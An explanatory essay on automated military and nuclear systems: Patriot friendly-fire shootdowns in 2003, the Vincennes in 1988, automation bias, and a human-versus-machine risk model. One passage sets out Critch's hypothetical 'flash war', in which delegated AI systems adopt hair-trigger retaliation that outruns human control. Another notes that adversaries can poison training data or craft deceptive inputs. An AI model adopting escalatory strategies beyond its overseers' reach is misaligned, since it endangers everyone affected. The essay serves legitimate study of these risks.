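# Automated military and nuclear systems: does the risk lie in the people or in the machines?

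## The two positions and how to compare them

Automated military systems are weapons, sensors and decision aids that carry out part of a military task without a person directing each step. Examples include an air-defence battery that identifies an incoming missile and fires at it, a network of satellites and computers that warns of nuclear attack, and software that picks targets out of surveillance images. Such systems predate the present interest in artificial intelligence (AI). The United States and the Soviet Union began building automatic nuclear command systems in the 1960s, as the international-relations scholars Michal Onderco and Madeline Zutt recount in Clingendael Spectator's *Will humans and/or machines save us from nuclear doomsday?* (2021).

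People disagree about where the fault lies when automated military and nuclear systems go badly wrong. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be a false alarm. In 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft. The *human-decision view* is that disasters come from people's choices to design, deploy or stop supervising automated systems, and not from machine error as such. The *system view* is that the danger lies in properties of the machine, such as error, speed, opacity and tight coupling, whoever is in charge. A common objection to the human-decision view, the *poor-judgement reply*, is that safety cannot depend on bad judgement being rare, because too many people would remove the human check or use it badly.

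### Terms

Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, communications, procedures and people through which a state orders, uses or withholds its nuclear weapons. It includes the satellite that detects a launch, the analyst who judges whether the warning is real, the head of government and the crew in the silo. "Automating" it can therefore mean anything from using software to sort radar returns to having software fire the missiles.

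A person is *in the loop* when the system needs that person's approval for each action, and *on the loop* when the system acts unless that person stops it. Neither arrangement guarantees *oversight*, which is a person's real ability to understand, question and stop what a system recommends or does. An officer with ten seconds to approve a target that software has chosen is in the loop but may have almost no oversight.

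Even with more time, the officer may be prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, warn of users "surrendering their judgment to the system in a crisis". Automation bias differs from *delegation*, a policy of handing a decision in advance to a subordinate or a machine, but it can produce much the same result without anyone adopting such a policy.

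### The human-decision view

As an argument, the human-decision view has three premises:

1. Automated systems make mistakes, and their builders can foresee the kinds of mistake, though not the day.
2. A mistake becomes a disaster only if nobody can stop it on its way from the computer to the weapon.
3. People decide whether anybody can. They choose what the system controls, how long an operator has, and who may say no.

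It follows that behind any automated disaster there is a human decision that, had it gone the other way, would have prevented it.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, gives the plainest statement of the view that the risk lies in people. EFF argues that blaming only the computer "obscures who is really at fault", since people put computers in charge and train them. It gives the example of a model trained on data in which a country under missile attack fires back nine times in ten. The first time that model mistakes a flock of birds for missiles, it will fire back. The outcome is terrible, but the model has done what its makers trained it to do. EFF proposes giving computers no power to launch, and building safeguards so that nobody can use generated voice or text to fake a launch order.

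Singer (2026) also takes the human-decision view, but by a different argument. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, an essay for the online magazine AI Frontiers, Singer doubts that leaders would delegate a launch at all. Some of the reasons are technical, since an enemy could manipulate the system's inputs and no data exist on how to fight a nuclear war. The main reasons are political. Singer argues that leaders trust their own judgement too much to hand over the most serious decision they will ever face, and that authoritarian leaders are the least willing to share power. A study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects found none that concerned nuclear decisions.

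Singer nevertheless thinks AI is making nuclear war more likely by affecting the people who decide whether to launch. The race to build AI makes every side feel less secure. AI also helps states deceive one another, and it makes an opponent's strength harder to judge because nobody can count algorithms the way they count ships. It guides manoeuvring hypersonic weapons that sensors detect late, which may cut the time to decide on a response from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. Singer therefore fears that people will choose to fire, whereas EFF fears that they will let machines decide.

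The argument's weak point is the word "can" in the second premise. An officer with an hour and two independent sources of data can stop a mistake, but in some sense so can an officer with two minutes and one screen. The problem is worse with a system that only gives advice. Its errors do harm only through a person's decisions, so somebody could always have stopped them, but that gives little protection if the person usually believes the screen.

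### The system view

People who hold the system view start from properties of the machine that remain when its staff change. One is that it makes errors operators find hard to anticipate. Horowitz and colleagues distinguish two generations of software. Older systems follow if-then rules written by experts. They are reliable in predictable settings but often poor in new ones, and armed forces have used them in nuclear operations for decades. Machine-learning systems derive their own rules from data and have different faults. An adversary can craft inputs that make such a system misidentify something with high confidence, or can corrupt the data from which it learns. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues knew of no fix for crafted inputs, and in 2026 Singer still lists making systems resistant to manipulation among the obstacles. War also produces many new situations. Singer notes that data from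 the counterinsurgencies in Iraq and Afghanistan are a poor guide to today's conflicts.

The other properties matter because they weaken the human check. Opacity prevents the operator from seeing why the system reached its output, and so from telling a good warning from a bad one. Speed leaves no time to find out. Tight coupling means that the parts are linked so closely that a failure in one reaches the next before anyone can step in, which carries the error on to the weapon. If this is right, competent and well-meaning staff will still have some disasters, and hiring better staff will reduce the number only so far.

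Defenders of the human-decision view reply that somebody bought the opaque system and somebody connected it to the missiles. This is true, but it is less convincing when the problem is speed. A government that faces an enemy's hypersonic weapon did not choose the short warning time; people in another capital did. The reply is also less convincing for encounters between rival automated forces. No state will reveal what its military AI can do, so Singer expects the systems to meet for the first time in a live crisis, where miscalculation is almost certain. Engineers on either side can test only their own half of that encounter.

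Still, the evidence does not show that automation is dangerous in itself. Airliners and nuclear power plants have become safer with it, and Horowitz and colleagues expect that good uses of it in nuclear operations could prevent accidents and give leaders more time. They think the effect depends on where the automation is used, its design and interface, and its operators' training and culture, all of which people decide.

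### The poor-judgement reply

The human-decision view can sound reassuring because people are able to decide well. The poor-judgement reply challenges that reassurance with two predictions, which need separate evidence: that people will remove oversight, and that people who keep it will use it badly.

According to Horowitz and colleagues, a state that doubts its nuclear forces would survive an enemy's first strike has a motive to replace people with risky automation, because automation may look like the only way to be sure of striking back. A regime that fears a coup has a further reason, since automated forces allow a few trusted people to keep control of the arsenal. This counts against Singer's argument about authoritarian leaders. A ruler who is jealous of power may refuse to share a decision with a machine, but may also prefer the machine to a general. Onderco and Zutt cite a similar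 suggestion by the scholar James Johnson, that more autocratic nuclear states tend towards riskier forms of automation.

The senior policy-makers whom Onderco and Zutt interviewed, however, were clear that people would always make the launch decision. Their view is some evidence, but officials in peacetime may be poor judges of what a frightened government would do. Such governments also don't have to be common to pose a risk, because a handful of people can decide for a whole arsenal, as the history of the Soviet retaliation system Perimeter suggests.

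Leaders might also give up control because they honestly misjudge what the machine can do. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described "flash wars" between automated forces in a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. In one version, leaders on both sides hand most military decisions to systems they wrongly believe are excellent at making them. The systems adopt hair-trigger threats of retaliation and inform the leaders, who agree that this is the best strategy. Then something sets off the retaliation, and the fighting moves too fast for anyone to stop.

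Sceptics seem too confident that no government would irrevocably give so much power to systems so bad at using it, although this does not make the scenario probable. They can argue that AI good enough to be considered for the task ought to be good enough to predict the catastrophe and warn of it. But leaders may have seen the same systems excel at other work and assumed that the skill carries over, and competition may push them to deploy the systems before anyone has examined them closely. Once a war has started, taking back control may seem more dangerous than leaving the systems in charge. The disagreement depends mainly on whether leaders can judge a system's competence at something nobody can rehearse in full. They would have to rely on war games, simulations and success in other fields, which cannot fully reproduce the conditions of a nuclear war.

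The prediction that people will use military and nuclear systems badly doesn't depend on delegating decisions to machines. The case for leaving nuclear decisions to people alone, Onderco and Zutt write, "assumes that all human beings will exercise good judgment". Behavioural research gives little support for that assumption. Some people who face a bad outcome become more willing to gamble to escape it, and attitudes to risk vary with culture and temperament. Onderco and Zutt give the example of a world leader who boasts about the size of a nuclear button. Singer adds that leaders in a hurry tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, many of the most dangerous American options came up in the early days, before longer discussion led to their rejection.

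These predictions call for different measures. A rule that a person must approve every launch directly addresses the problem if people are removing the human check. But if the problem is that people use the check badly, the same rule may protect the source of the harm. Bad human judgement is not an argument for machines, since people with the same failings will specify, buy and maintain them.

### What "the risk lies in" can mean

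The disagreement is partly about words. "The risk lies in X" can mean that X caused the disaster, is to blame for it, or is the best place to intervene.

One cause does not rule out another. If a false alarm reaches an officer whose orders allow two minutes for a reply, the disaster may need both the false alarm and the order, so there is no point in asking which was the real cause. Blame applies only to someone who could have known better and acted otherwise, which no radar or launch computer could. The human-decision view is therefore right about blame, but this is weak support for it, because machines could not be blamed in any case.

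The best place to intervene depends on cost and effect, and it may not be where the blame lies. A factory may hold a careless supervisor responsible for an injury and still put a guard on the press. Similarly, EFF can consistently blame people while proposing, as its main remedy, a limit on what the machine can do. The poor-judgement reply does not excuse anybody. Reckless decisions are still blameworthy when they are common, but their frequency affects whether it is wise to rely on people deciding better next time.

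### Two theories of accidents

Sociologists had a version of this dispute before military AI became a public issue. Charles Perrow set out normal accident theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book that grew out of work on the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that small failures will sooner or later combine into a large one in any technology that meets two conditions. Its parts interact in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see, and they are tightly coupled, so that trouble spreads quickly and leaves little slack for recovery. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because the structure of the system produces them, however rare they are. Extra safety devices may not help, since each one adds parts and therefore new interactions. Such systems are also hard to staff, because people on the spot need freedom to improvise when interactions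 are complex, but tight coupling requires drill and central control.

High-reliability theory began with researchers at Berkeley, among them Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, who studied organisations that run hazardous technology with very few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They attributed the record to leaders who make safety a high priority, overlapping checks, constant training, and a habit of letting whoever knows most take charge in an emergency. They concluded that people can build oversight that works even when the technology is complex and fast. The theory fits the human-decision view, though it also holds that such oversight is expensive and decays without attention. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested this theory and Perrow's against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found more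 support for Perrow's. However, Horowitz and colleagues observe that accidents have often raised tensions between states but that no known war has begun by accident, a record that either good organisations or a few decades of luck could produce.

### A simple comparison

Some of the disagreement is quantitative. The simplified model below is a way to compare the positions. It does not come from the literature, and its numbers are illustrative. The machine error rate, *e*, is the chance that the system gives a dangerously wrong output in a given situation. The missed-error rate, *m*, is the chance that the human check fails to catch such an error. The human-added error rate, *h*, is the chance that a person causes a disaster when the machine was right.

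Without a human check the risk is simply *e*. With one, disaster can come about in two ways: the machine errs and the person misses it, or the machine is right and the person goes wrong. The risk is then

e·m + (1 − e)·h

and the check helps only if

(1 − e)·h < e·(1 − m)

In words, the disasters that people add must be fewer than the machine errors that they catch.

Suppose the machine errs in 1% of situations and the human check misses 30% of its errors. If people add a disaster in 0.1% of the situations where the machine was right (*h* = 0.1%), the total risk is about 0.4%, well below the machine's 1% alone. If *h* is 1%, the total is about 1.3%, and the check has made things worse. The break-even value of *h* is about 0.7%. If the machine's error rate then falls to 0.1%, while the crew still misses 30% of errors and *h* is 0.1%, the check raises the risk from 0.1% to about 0.13%. The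 reasonable version of the case for taking people out is that the same crew can clearly reduce the risk with a poor machine but slightly increase it with a good one.

Both positions can be stated fairly well in these terms. Supporters of the human-decision view think good design and training can keep *m* and *h* low. Supporters of the system view think speed and opacity keep *e* and *m* above a minimum that no training can lower. If people remove the check, which is one half of the poor-judgement reply, the risk returns to *e* and the quality of the crew no longer matters. If they use the check badly, *m* or *h* is high.

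The formula includes only one kind of disaster, but a warning system can either report a nonexistent attack or miss a real one, and the two errors are not equally bad. The formula also covers only a single situation, while small risks accumulate. If each of a hundred independent situations has a 0.4% chance of disaster, the chance that at least one ends in disaster is about one in three. The formula also leaves out wars that leaders start for reasons unconnected with any machine's output, and the arms race that worries Singer.

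The most serious omission is that *e*, *m* and *h* affect one another. Operators who rarely see a machine fail stop checking it. Suppose the error rate halves from 1% to 0.5%, but the crew's growing trust raises the share of missed errors from 30% to 70%. With *h* at 0.1%, the total risk still rises from about 0.40% to about 0.45%. Shorter warning times probably raise both *m* and *h*, and engineers who count on a human check may accept a larger *e*. People set all three numbers through what they buy, how they train crews and how much time they allow, but they cannot set each one independently.

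## Air defence shootdowns: the Patriot in 2003 and the USS Vincennes in 1988

In the opening weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side, killing three airmen. In 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. In each case, the crew thought an enemy was attacking. The Patriot computers reported missiles that did not exist, and the soldiers believed them. The Vincennes's computer had the airliner's correct altitude, but the sailors misreported it. These are different failures of human checking, and they need different remedies.

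### How a Patriot battery fires

The Patriot is a US Army system of radars, computers and missile launchers. When the radar picks up an object, the computer uses its flight path and other characteristics to classify it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radars). Two soldiers in a truck-mounted control station see the result as a symbol on a screen. The system can also send a coded identification friend or foe (IFF) radio query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically.

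The Patriot's operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode but only on the loop in automatic mode, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s and led the Army's internal study of its operators after the 2003 shootdowns. He considers automatic mode nearly all-or-nothing, with few points where an operator can influence the computer's reasoning.

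### The Tornado

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen instantly. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry, is the fullest public account. At 2:48 in the morning, the pilot had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet. The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Tornado's descent happened to match the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

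The board thought the computer's criteria were much too broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, when they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But the Army had trained its Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

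The unanswered query had two causes. The Tornado's encrypted transponder had a fault, most likely a kind of power failure that the cockpit displays might not show. The battery could also have queried a simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded those codes. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the soldiers could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, and they could not see the wider picture of what was in the air. The planners who set the procedures for returning aircraft had also not accounted for where the Patriot batteries were.

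Accounts differ on whether a person or the computer fired. Hawley writes that such shootdowns had been waiting to happen since the Army "flipped the engagement mode switch to automatic". The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, describes the Patriot's operating protocol in the war as "largely automatic". FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the battery was in "autonomous mode". That phrase probably caused some of the confusion, because in the British summary "autonomous" means that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, regardless of who or what fired. The summary says that the crew "launched the missile" and discusses what would have happened if they had delayed. The most natural reading is that people decided to fire, although the summary never states which mode the battery was in.

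The sources also disagree about how much time the crew had. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory report, puts it at less than ten seconds, while the British board of inquiry puts it at a minute. The British figure seems more reliable, since the board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, whereas Hawley mentions his figure only in passing. A minute would have given the crew time to consult someone, if anyone was available.

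US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a narrower explanation. It attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board counted the transponder as one of eight contributory factors. The crew followed the rules, but most of the other factors were things that people had decided or neglected before that night, as we would expect if the human-decision view were right.

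### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look at any target before firing. Hawley writes that units therefore put their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. The computer could still choose a target, but nothing would fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

This check failed on 2 April, when two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from a mission near Karbala. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars operating close together could produce false ballistic missile tracks when they followed the same aircraft. One battery reported an incoming missile to the battalion's command centre, which accepted the report. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front reported the missile too. Central Command's summary, as given in The Washington Post's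 *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), found that each report made the operators more confident in the others. The second report was weaker confirmation than it seemed, because both batteries used the same kind of radar and software.

In *Blue On Blue* (2004), Robert Riggs, a television reporter who had travelled with the battalion before the shootdown, uses unnamed military sources to describe what the crew saw. The screen showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the second battery's position. An operator could have pressed a tab to check whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft, but the Patriots were in the air before anybody did.

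According to Hawley, the tactical director at the command centre gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure. The interceptor carried its own seeker and was built to destroy its target by hitting it. The seeker detected no ballistic missile where one was expected, but it did detect the F/A-18, and the interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

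Central Command's version differs on what was ordered. In the Post's account, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Riggs's sources agree with Hawley that the order was to bring the launchers up and that the launch followed automatically. Riggs also reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, so the disagreement may be impossible to settle. If Hawley is right, a person made the final decision without knowing it. The case then fits the system view well. It also supports Perrow's warning that a new safety measure can create new interactions, since the standby rule meant that an ordinary preparatory order could launch a missile.

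The Army later replaced the standby arrangement with a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. Hawley describes the setting as a step back from fully automated operation in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011).

Crews caught the same error in two other cases. According to Riggs's sources, another Patriot battery about 100 miles to the south saw the second F/A-18 turn into a missile symbol. It had orders to launch, but its officers checked the flight data first and held fire. The next day, the battery that had been involved in White's death saw fifteen missile tracks at once and lost contact with the command centre. It had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. The first crew had more time than the one that fired, and the second had a recent reason for doubt, but both cases suggest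 that soldiers who know how a system fails are much better at catching its failures.

More Patriot crews could have been warned about false missile tracks. According to an internal Army report accidentally posted on a public website, a battery in Jordan had seen them before the invasion, but the news did not reach units in Kuwait supporting the Marines. In Kuwait, Riggs's team saw an alert end when an employee of Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and shouted at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down an F-18. Raytheon's training equipment could not reproduce the false tracks for practice.

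An Army board wanted to reprimand the tactical director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command eventually announced that it would discipline nobody.

### Rare errors in a crowded sky

The Patriot also engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board judged eight of those engagements successes and the ninth a probable success. But American batteries fired in only eleven engagements, and two of them (18%) were against friendly aircraft.

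A low error rate can produce a bad record of this kind. The board counted some 41,000 coalition sorties in the thirty days of the war, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. With about 60 Patriot units watching, there were millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. Suppose, for illustration, that the system detected every real missile and mistook only one friendly sortie in 4,000 for a missile. It would have classified 99.975% of friendly sorties correctly but still raised about ten false alarms alongside nine real ones. A crew that believed every alarm would have been wrong more than half the time.

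Trusting the computer makes sense under a heavy missile attack, when most objects on the screen are missiles and hesitation may get people killed. The Defense Science Board thought the Patriot's protocols and software suited those conditions but were poorly suited to Iraq in 2003. Whether to trust the computer therefore depended partly on how many friendly aircraft were flying, which was unrelated to the computer's quality.

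Not firing can also lead to deaths. In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile because its computer's timing had drifted after long continuous use. The missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. Ding reports that technical specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that anyone would run the computer for so long without a restart. After the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for that, so in Hawley's view the order effectively took the Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

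### Decisions made years earlier

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the head of the Army's air defence branch, asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate the causes of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns. He was worried about the operators' "lack of vigilance" and their "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed staff and watched crews train. It concluded that the operators' failings stemmed from decisions that developers, software engineers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

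One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the automatic mode's firing logic was adapted from Safeguard, an American missile-defence system that the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to intercept the first wave of a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Once a person had authorised it to fight, the computer ran most of the battle, which Hawley considers reasonable given what was at stake. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are far more objects that could be mistaken for an enemy. Early studies, to which Hawley contributed, found that the automatic mode handled unusual or ambiguous situations too poorly to be used against aircraft. When the Army first fielded the Patriot in the 1980s, it advised leaving that mode off.

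The Army changed its mind about automatic operation during the 1991 Gulf War. Crews switched Patriot to automatic against Scuds because an engagement with a ballistic missile is too fast and too complicated for a person to direct. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army was very pleased with the system. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about the human side of automation, but by his own account it had no effect. The Army later used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

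Meanwhile, operational tests showed that the Patriot sometimes misclassified objects it detected. Developers did not fully correct the problem in later software, and the information was not added to training or procedures. Everybody assumed that operators would make up for the computer's known errors, but no test established that they could. In terms of the previous section's model, the designers were relying on a low missed-error rate that nobody had measured.

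Hawley's account calls for some caution because it is partly about his own warnings coming true. But other investigators found much the same. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the crews' "rote drills" and said that the Patriot was too lethal for soldiers with such limited training. An Army briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), said that twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had eroded the skills for tracking aircraft. The Defense Science Board noted that the encrypted IFF system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and said it "remains puzzled" why nobody had fixed the problem.

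All this supports the human-decision view, but it is not reassuring, because the decisions were made by many people over 25 years, and those people were not reckless. Each could leave a problem to someone further down the line, until it reached two soldiers in a truck. If ordinary institutions behave like this, the poor-judgement reply does not depend on people being unusually foolish. The problems also continued after 2003. When the Army tested new Patriot software in 2006, friendly-fire shots and the conditions that cause them were "still all-too-frequent". In 2011 Hawley quoted the Pentagon's head of operational testing as saying that operating the system still required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

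Hawley has also become less sure that training is enough. The operator of an automated system has to stay alert through long periods in which nothing happens, then understand a complicated situation in seconds. People are very bad at this, and Hawley calls reliable human supervision of such a system "an unreasonable performance expectation". The rules have not helped much. For about twenty years, American air defences operated under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined, and in Hawley's experience having anyone at all at the controls was enough to satisfy it. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

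### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. The cruiser carried Aegis, a system that tracks objects in the air and at sea and pairs weapons with targets. It was then one of the most complex weapon systems in service. Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas airport, which civilian and military aircraft shared, and appeared on the ship's radar at 10:47. The crew took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. At 10:51 Captain Will Rogers decided to fire.

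The US Navy's investigation, known as the Fogarty report, found that Aegis had supplied accurate data. As Ding summarises it, the system showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, while the crew reported it descending towards the ship. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, add from the same investigation that the officer in charge of anti-air warfare could have seen the true altitude on the system's display but did not check. Aegis could not tell one type of aircraft from another, so the crew identified the aircraft as an F-14 themselves. The ship sent several radio warnings, and the crew treated the pilot's silence as a sign of hostility, although the pilot was probably not listening to those channels.

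Kristen Dotterway, a naval officer who reconstructed the events in 1992, offers a way to reconcile the investigation's finding with accounts that blame the computer. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner under the number 4474. The frigate Sides was tracking it as 4131, and Aegis automatically adopted that number and gave 4474 to an American naval aircraft landing on a carrier. If a sailor then asked for the altitude of 4474, the computer would have correctly reported the altitude of the naval aircraft, which was descending. Another explanation is that somebody read the airliner's falling range as a falling altitude. In either case, Aegis could have had accurate data but presented it in a way that made the mistake more likely.

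The crew of the Sides judged the aircraft better, even though their ship had no Aegis and relied on a data link for the same information. Their captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a warplane, and their specialists recognised its civilian transponder code at almost the moment the Vincennes fired. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the Vincennes was also fighting gunboats and the aircraft was heading straight for it. Rogers also had to consider what had happened a year earlier, when the captain of the frigate Stark did not fire on an approaching Iraqi jet, which then killed 37 sailors. American commanders had since received more latitude to shoot first.

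In the earlier model, the Patriot crews missed machine errors, while the Vincennes crew added an error of their own. More scepticism about the computer would have saved the Tornado, but the Vincennes crew needed to pay closer attention to what their computer was showing. After 2003 the Defense Science Board recommended "more operator involvement and control" for the Patriot. That was sensible for the Patriot, but the Vincennes already had plenty of both, and its crew needed a clearer display and somebody with the time to read it. Bode and Watts therefore reject the idea that the sailors simply trusted Aegis too little, and put most of the blame on the complexity of how crew and machine worked together.

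People also misidentify targets without prompting from a computer. Two days after the Tornado shootdown, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot believed the radar belonged to an enemy missile site and fired on the battery. Nobody was hurt. In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed a second aircraft. According to Task & Purpose, the inquiry called the incident "preventable" and found that physical and psychological strain may have affected the sailors on watch. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a voice on the radio calling "Stop shooting at us". The officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

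### Who trusts the machine too much

The Army taught its Patriot crews to trust the system, so their behaviour does not show how people without that training would treat a computer's advice. Michael Horowitz, a co-author of the 2019 study of nuclear automation, and Lauren Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. Some received advice described as coming from a human analyst or an AI system, and the researchers varied how competent they said the adviser was.

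People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little skill overrate themselves. The participants were members of the public who were not under attack, and the researchers compared people who already differed in knowledge, so the experiment cannot show what a training course would do. But the result fits Hawley's complaint about drills, because a crew that knows the routine but not how the software fails may be the most likely to trust it too much.

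### Software acquisition as an explanation

Ding thinks the usual theories of such accidents, normal accident theory and high-reliability theory, start too late because they mostly cover what happens once a system is in service. He starts with the contract to build it. The Pentagon has typically bought software by the waterfall method, in which officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the product, and its users can comment only near the end, when changing the design is expensive. Ding expects this to produce confusing displays, as well as hazards that nobody discovers because the developers do not know how operators will use the system. He expects other hazards to be well known but too costly to remove by the time anyone reports them.

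Perrow would expect accidents to come from surprising combinations of events, and the high-reliability school would expect them to come from poor training and organisation. Ding instead expects foreseeable faults that survived because of how the government bought the software.

In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, argued that Aegis, the combat system later used on the Vincennes, should display whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Unlike most of the other developers, Jaffe had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of Aegis. He lost the argument, so controllers had to compare altitudes from different moments in their heads or on a scratch pad during combat. Jaffe recalls that the Navy reviewed the requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. His recollection may favour his own side, but there is also evidence from before the shootdown.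 Congress's General Accounting Office had been collecting criticisms of the Aegis tests since 1987, including that crews could work out the direction and timing of the mock attacks. The Navy's 153-page report on the shootdown does not mention RCA.

The Tornado shootdown is weaker evidence for Ding's theory. The misclassification problem was known from testing, as his theory predicts, and broad criteria in the software helped to cause the accident. But of the eight factors the British board listed, only those criteria plainly concern software. Raytheon's software development has little to do with radios still in transit, codes that nobody had loaded, a broken transponder on a British aircraft or a badly planned route. Raytheon did not set the rules of engagement either.

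Ding concedes that the F/A-18 shootdown best fits normal accident theory, because interference between the radars was hard to foresee. He may be conceding the wrong point, since false tracks had already appeared in Jordan and Kuwait before the war and should not have surprised anyone by April. One unit's experience did not reach the others, which is the kind of failure high-reliability theory is about. The interaction between the standby launchers and the automatic mode was more surprising, and commanders in the field had created it only days before.

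He also doubts that more experienced Patriot operators would have reduced the risk much, since they would have had so little time and information. The battery that disobeyed its launch order is evidence against this, if Riggs's sources are right. Better crews might well have saved White, even with the same faulty software.

The choice of cases is also a problem. Ding examines three accidents and one success, all American. The success is the planning software for the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, which an Air Force unit called Kessel Run had developed with constant feedback from users. When the number of flights overwhelmed the software, the engineers had it working again within 12 hours. The quick repair is encouraging, but the operation lasted 17 days, and a failure was more likely to send an aircraft to the wrong airfield than to shoot one down. To show that the waterfall method causes accidents,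 Ding would also need to know how many systems built that way have never had a serious accident.

Ding's evidence supports the claim that bad acquisition explains why the crews had such poor tools, and often why their systems were so complex and tightly coupled. It does not show that acquisition explains these disasters better than the rival theories do, because acquisition does not explain why one crew fired and another, with much the same tools, did not. Ding partly accepts this limit, since he argues that acquisition can contribute to the causes in the other two theories. His approach is useful in practice because it identifies decisions that people could have changed without the time pressure of combat. He is more hesitant about applying his remedy to nuclear command and control, where the stakes may be too high for software that engineers keep revising without detailed requirements fixed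 in advance.

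## False missile warnings, 1979 to 1983

Between 1979 and 1983, American and Soviet warning systems falsely reported missile attacks. Test data set off an American alarm in November 1979, and a faulty computer chip set off two more in June 1980. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Each time, officers decided that the warning was false, and nobody launched a nuclear weapon. The American officers had a second source of information and used it to judge the warnings, while the Patriot crews of 2003 faced a similar problem with little more than one screen.

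### How the United States checked a warning

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters inside a mountain in Colorado, collected data from satellites that detected the heat of missile engines and from ground radars that tracked the missiles. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by the US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), calls this pairing a fundamental part of the design because each kind of sensor can check the other.

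NORAD sent its analysis to three other command posts: Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and a reserve centre in Maryland. These posts also received data directly from the satellites and some of the radars, so an officer at SAC could compare NORAD's analysis with the sensor data.

Officers discussed a doubtful warning in a telephone conference at one of three levels. At the lowest, the missile display conference, duty officers looked at the data. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people and set off precautions to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever called one. Missile display conferences were routine, and in 1979 there were 1,544 about events that posed no threat and 78 about possible threats.

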